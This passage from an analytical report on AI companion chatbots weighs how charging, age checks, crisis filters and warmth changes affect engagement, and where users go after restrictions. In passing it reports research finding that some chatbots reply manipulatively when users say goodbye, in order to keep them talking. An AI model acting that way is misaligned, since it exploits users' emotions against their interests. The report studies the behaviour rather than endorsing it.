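Chai also reduced access to its app when it began charging for it in some countries, but the reason it gave was the cost of computing. In Australia, the new codes on age-restricted material were probably a reason too. Charging works in some ways like a weak age check, because children are less likely to have a payment card, though they could get around it with a parent's app store account.

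A large user base is not always worth having, as a company shows when it turns away free users to save money. According to Sacra, Chai reached about $40 million in annual revenue with over 10 million users, or about 33 cents per user a month. That is less than Character.AI earned from each monthly user in August 2026, though Chai has not said over what period it counts users. Replika has far fewer users and earns more from each, mainly through subscriptions.

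A company can survive on low revenue per user if its conversations are cheap enough to run, and Chai's smaller models help reduce that cost. When a safeguard excludes someone who never pays, Chai saves computing power and loses only the chance that they would have subscribed later, whereas an app that relies on advertising loses income the same day. Chai has not published user numbers from before and after it started charging, so the size of the loss is unknown.

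In June 2026, small developers told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that age checks drive users away. They have an interest in saying so because they would have to pay for the checks, and their impressions are weaker evidence than an A/B test. But the claim is plausible, since people who use an app for private, often sexual, conversations have a particular reason not to upload a passport, and they may trust a tiny company less than Apple or Google.

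Research on pornography sites suggests a similar pattern. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), Lang and colleagues studied American states that required these sites to check users' ages. Searches for Pornhub, which largely complied by blocking access, fell by 51%. Searches for a large site that did not comply rose by 48%, and searches for VPNs rose by 24%. The study measured searches rather than visits, and people don't form relationships with video sites as they can with companion chatbots. Still, it suggests that many users will look for an unrestricted alternative before they accept an age check.

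The developers' complaint is strongest where their rivals ignore the rules. If every app had to check ages, users couldn't avoid the checks by switching apps, so each developer would lose fewer of them. California's plan to have phones send apps an age signal would also remove most of the inconvenience.

### Safeguards that cost little

Some safeguards should reduce use far less than a ban or an identity check, because most users never encounter them. In the worked example of a service with one million weekly users, the crisis filter flagged about 1.1% of them each week. Even if every flagged user saw a helpline message and closed the app for the day, the company would lose only one day's use each week from about one user in 90.

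Companies would also lose little usage time if their chatbots stopped replying manipulatively when users say goodbye. The most effective reply that De Freitas and colleagues tested kept people only 82 seconds longer than a neutral farewell, about 1% of the two hours that Character.AI reports as its daily average.

OpenAI tried another targeted approach in September 2025, when it began moving sensitive conversations to a more careful model. Some GPT-4o users objected when they noticed that the model had changed partway through a conversation. The method spares most users but still interrupts some users' relationships with the chatbot at emotional moments, which is hard to avoid when the aim is to change how it responds at those moments.

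Making a chatbot less warm affects every user, so it should reduce engagement more than a restriction that affects only some. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots lost more than half of their lead in engagement over a month, so much of the drop from reducing warmth may be temporary. A company that judges a change by a test lasting a few hours, as Chai did in early 2025, would see the full initial drop and might abandon a safeguard that users would have got used to.

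These estimates come from experiments and invented examples, because companies have not published A/B tests of their crisis referrals or break reminders. They are still consistent with the three episodes. The safeguards that led many users to leave or protest changed the character they had come for or shut them out of the main activity.

### Where users go next

The benefit of a restriction depends partly on what people do after they leave. Suppose a ban removes 1,000 teenagers from an app, and those who move to another app face twice the risk there. If 300 move, total risk falls by 40%. If 500 move, it stays the same, and if more than 500 move, it rises.

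Character.AI's users had many alternatives that were less safe. Only two of the 16 platforms that Wei and colleagues tested were safer than Character.AI. In the audit of goodbyes, Talkie gave manipulative replies more than twice as often as Character.AI. These figures do not show that Character.AI's former users moved to Talkie. Total downloads or visits cannot show this either, since a rival can grow by attracting people who never used Character.AI.

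Some people who left Replika in 2023 moved to Soulmate, a smaller app with fewer restrictions on sexual conversation, which closed that September. In *Deletion, Departure, Death*, Banks (2024) surveyed Soulmate users as they were losing their companions. Their reactions ranged from indifference to the kind of grief that follows a death.
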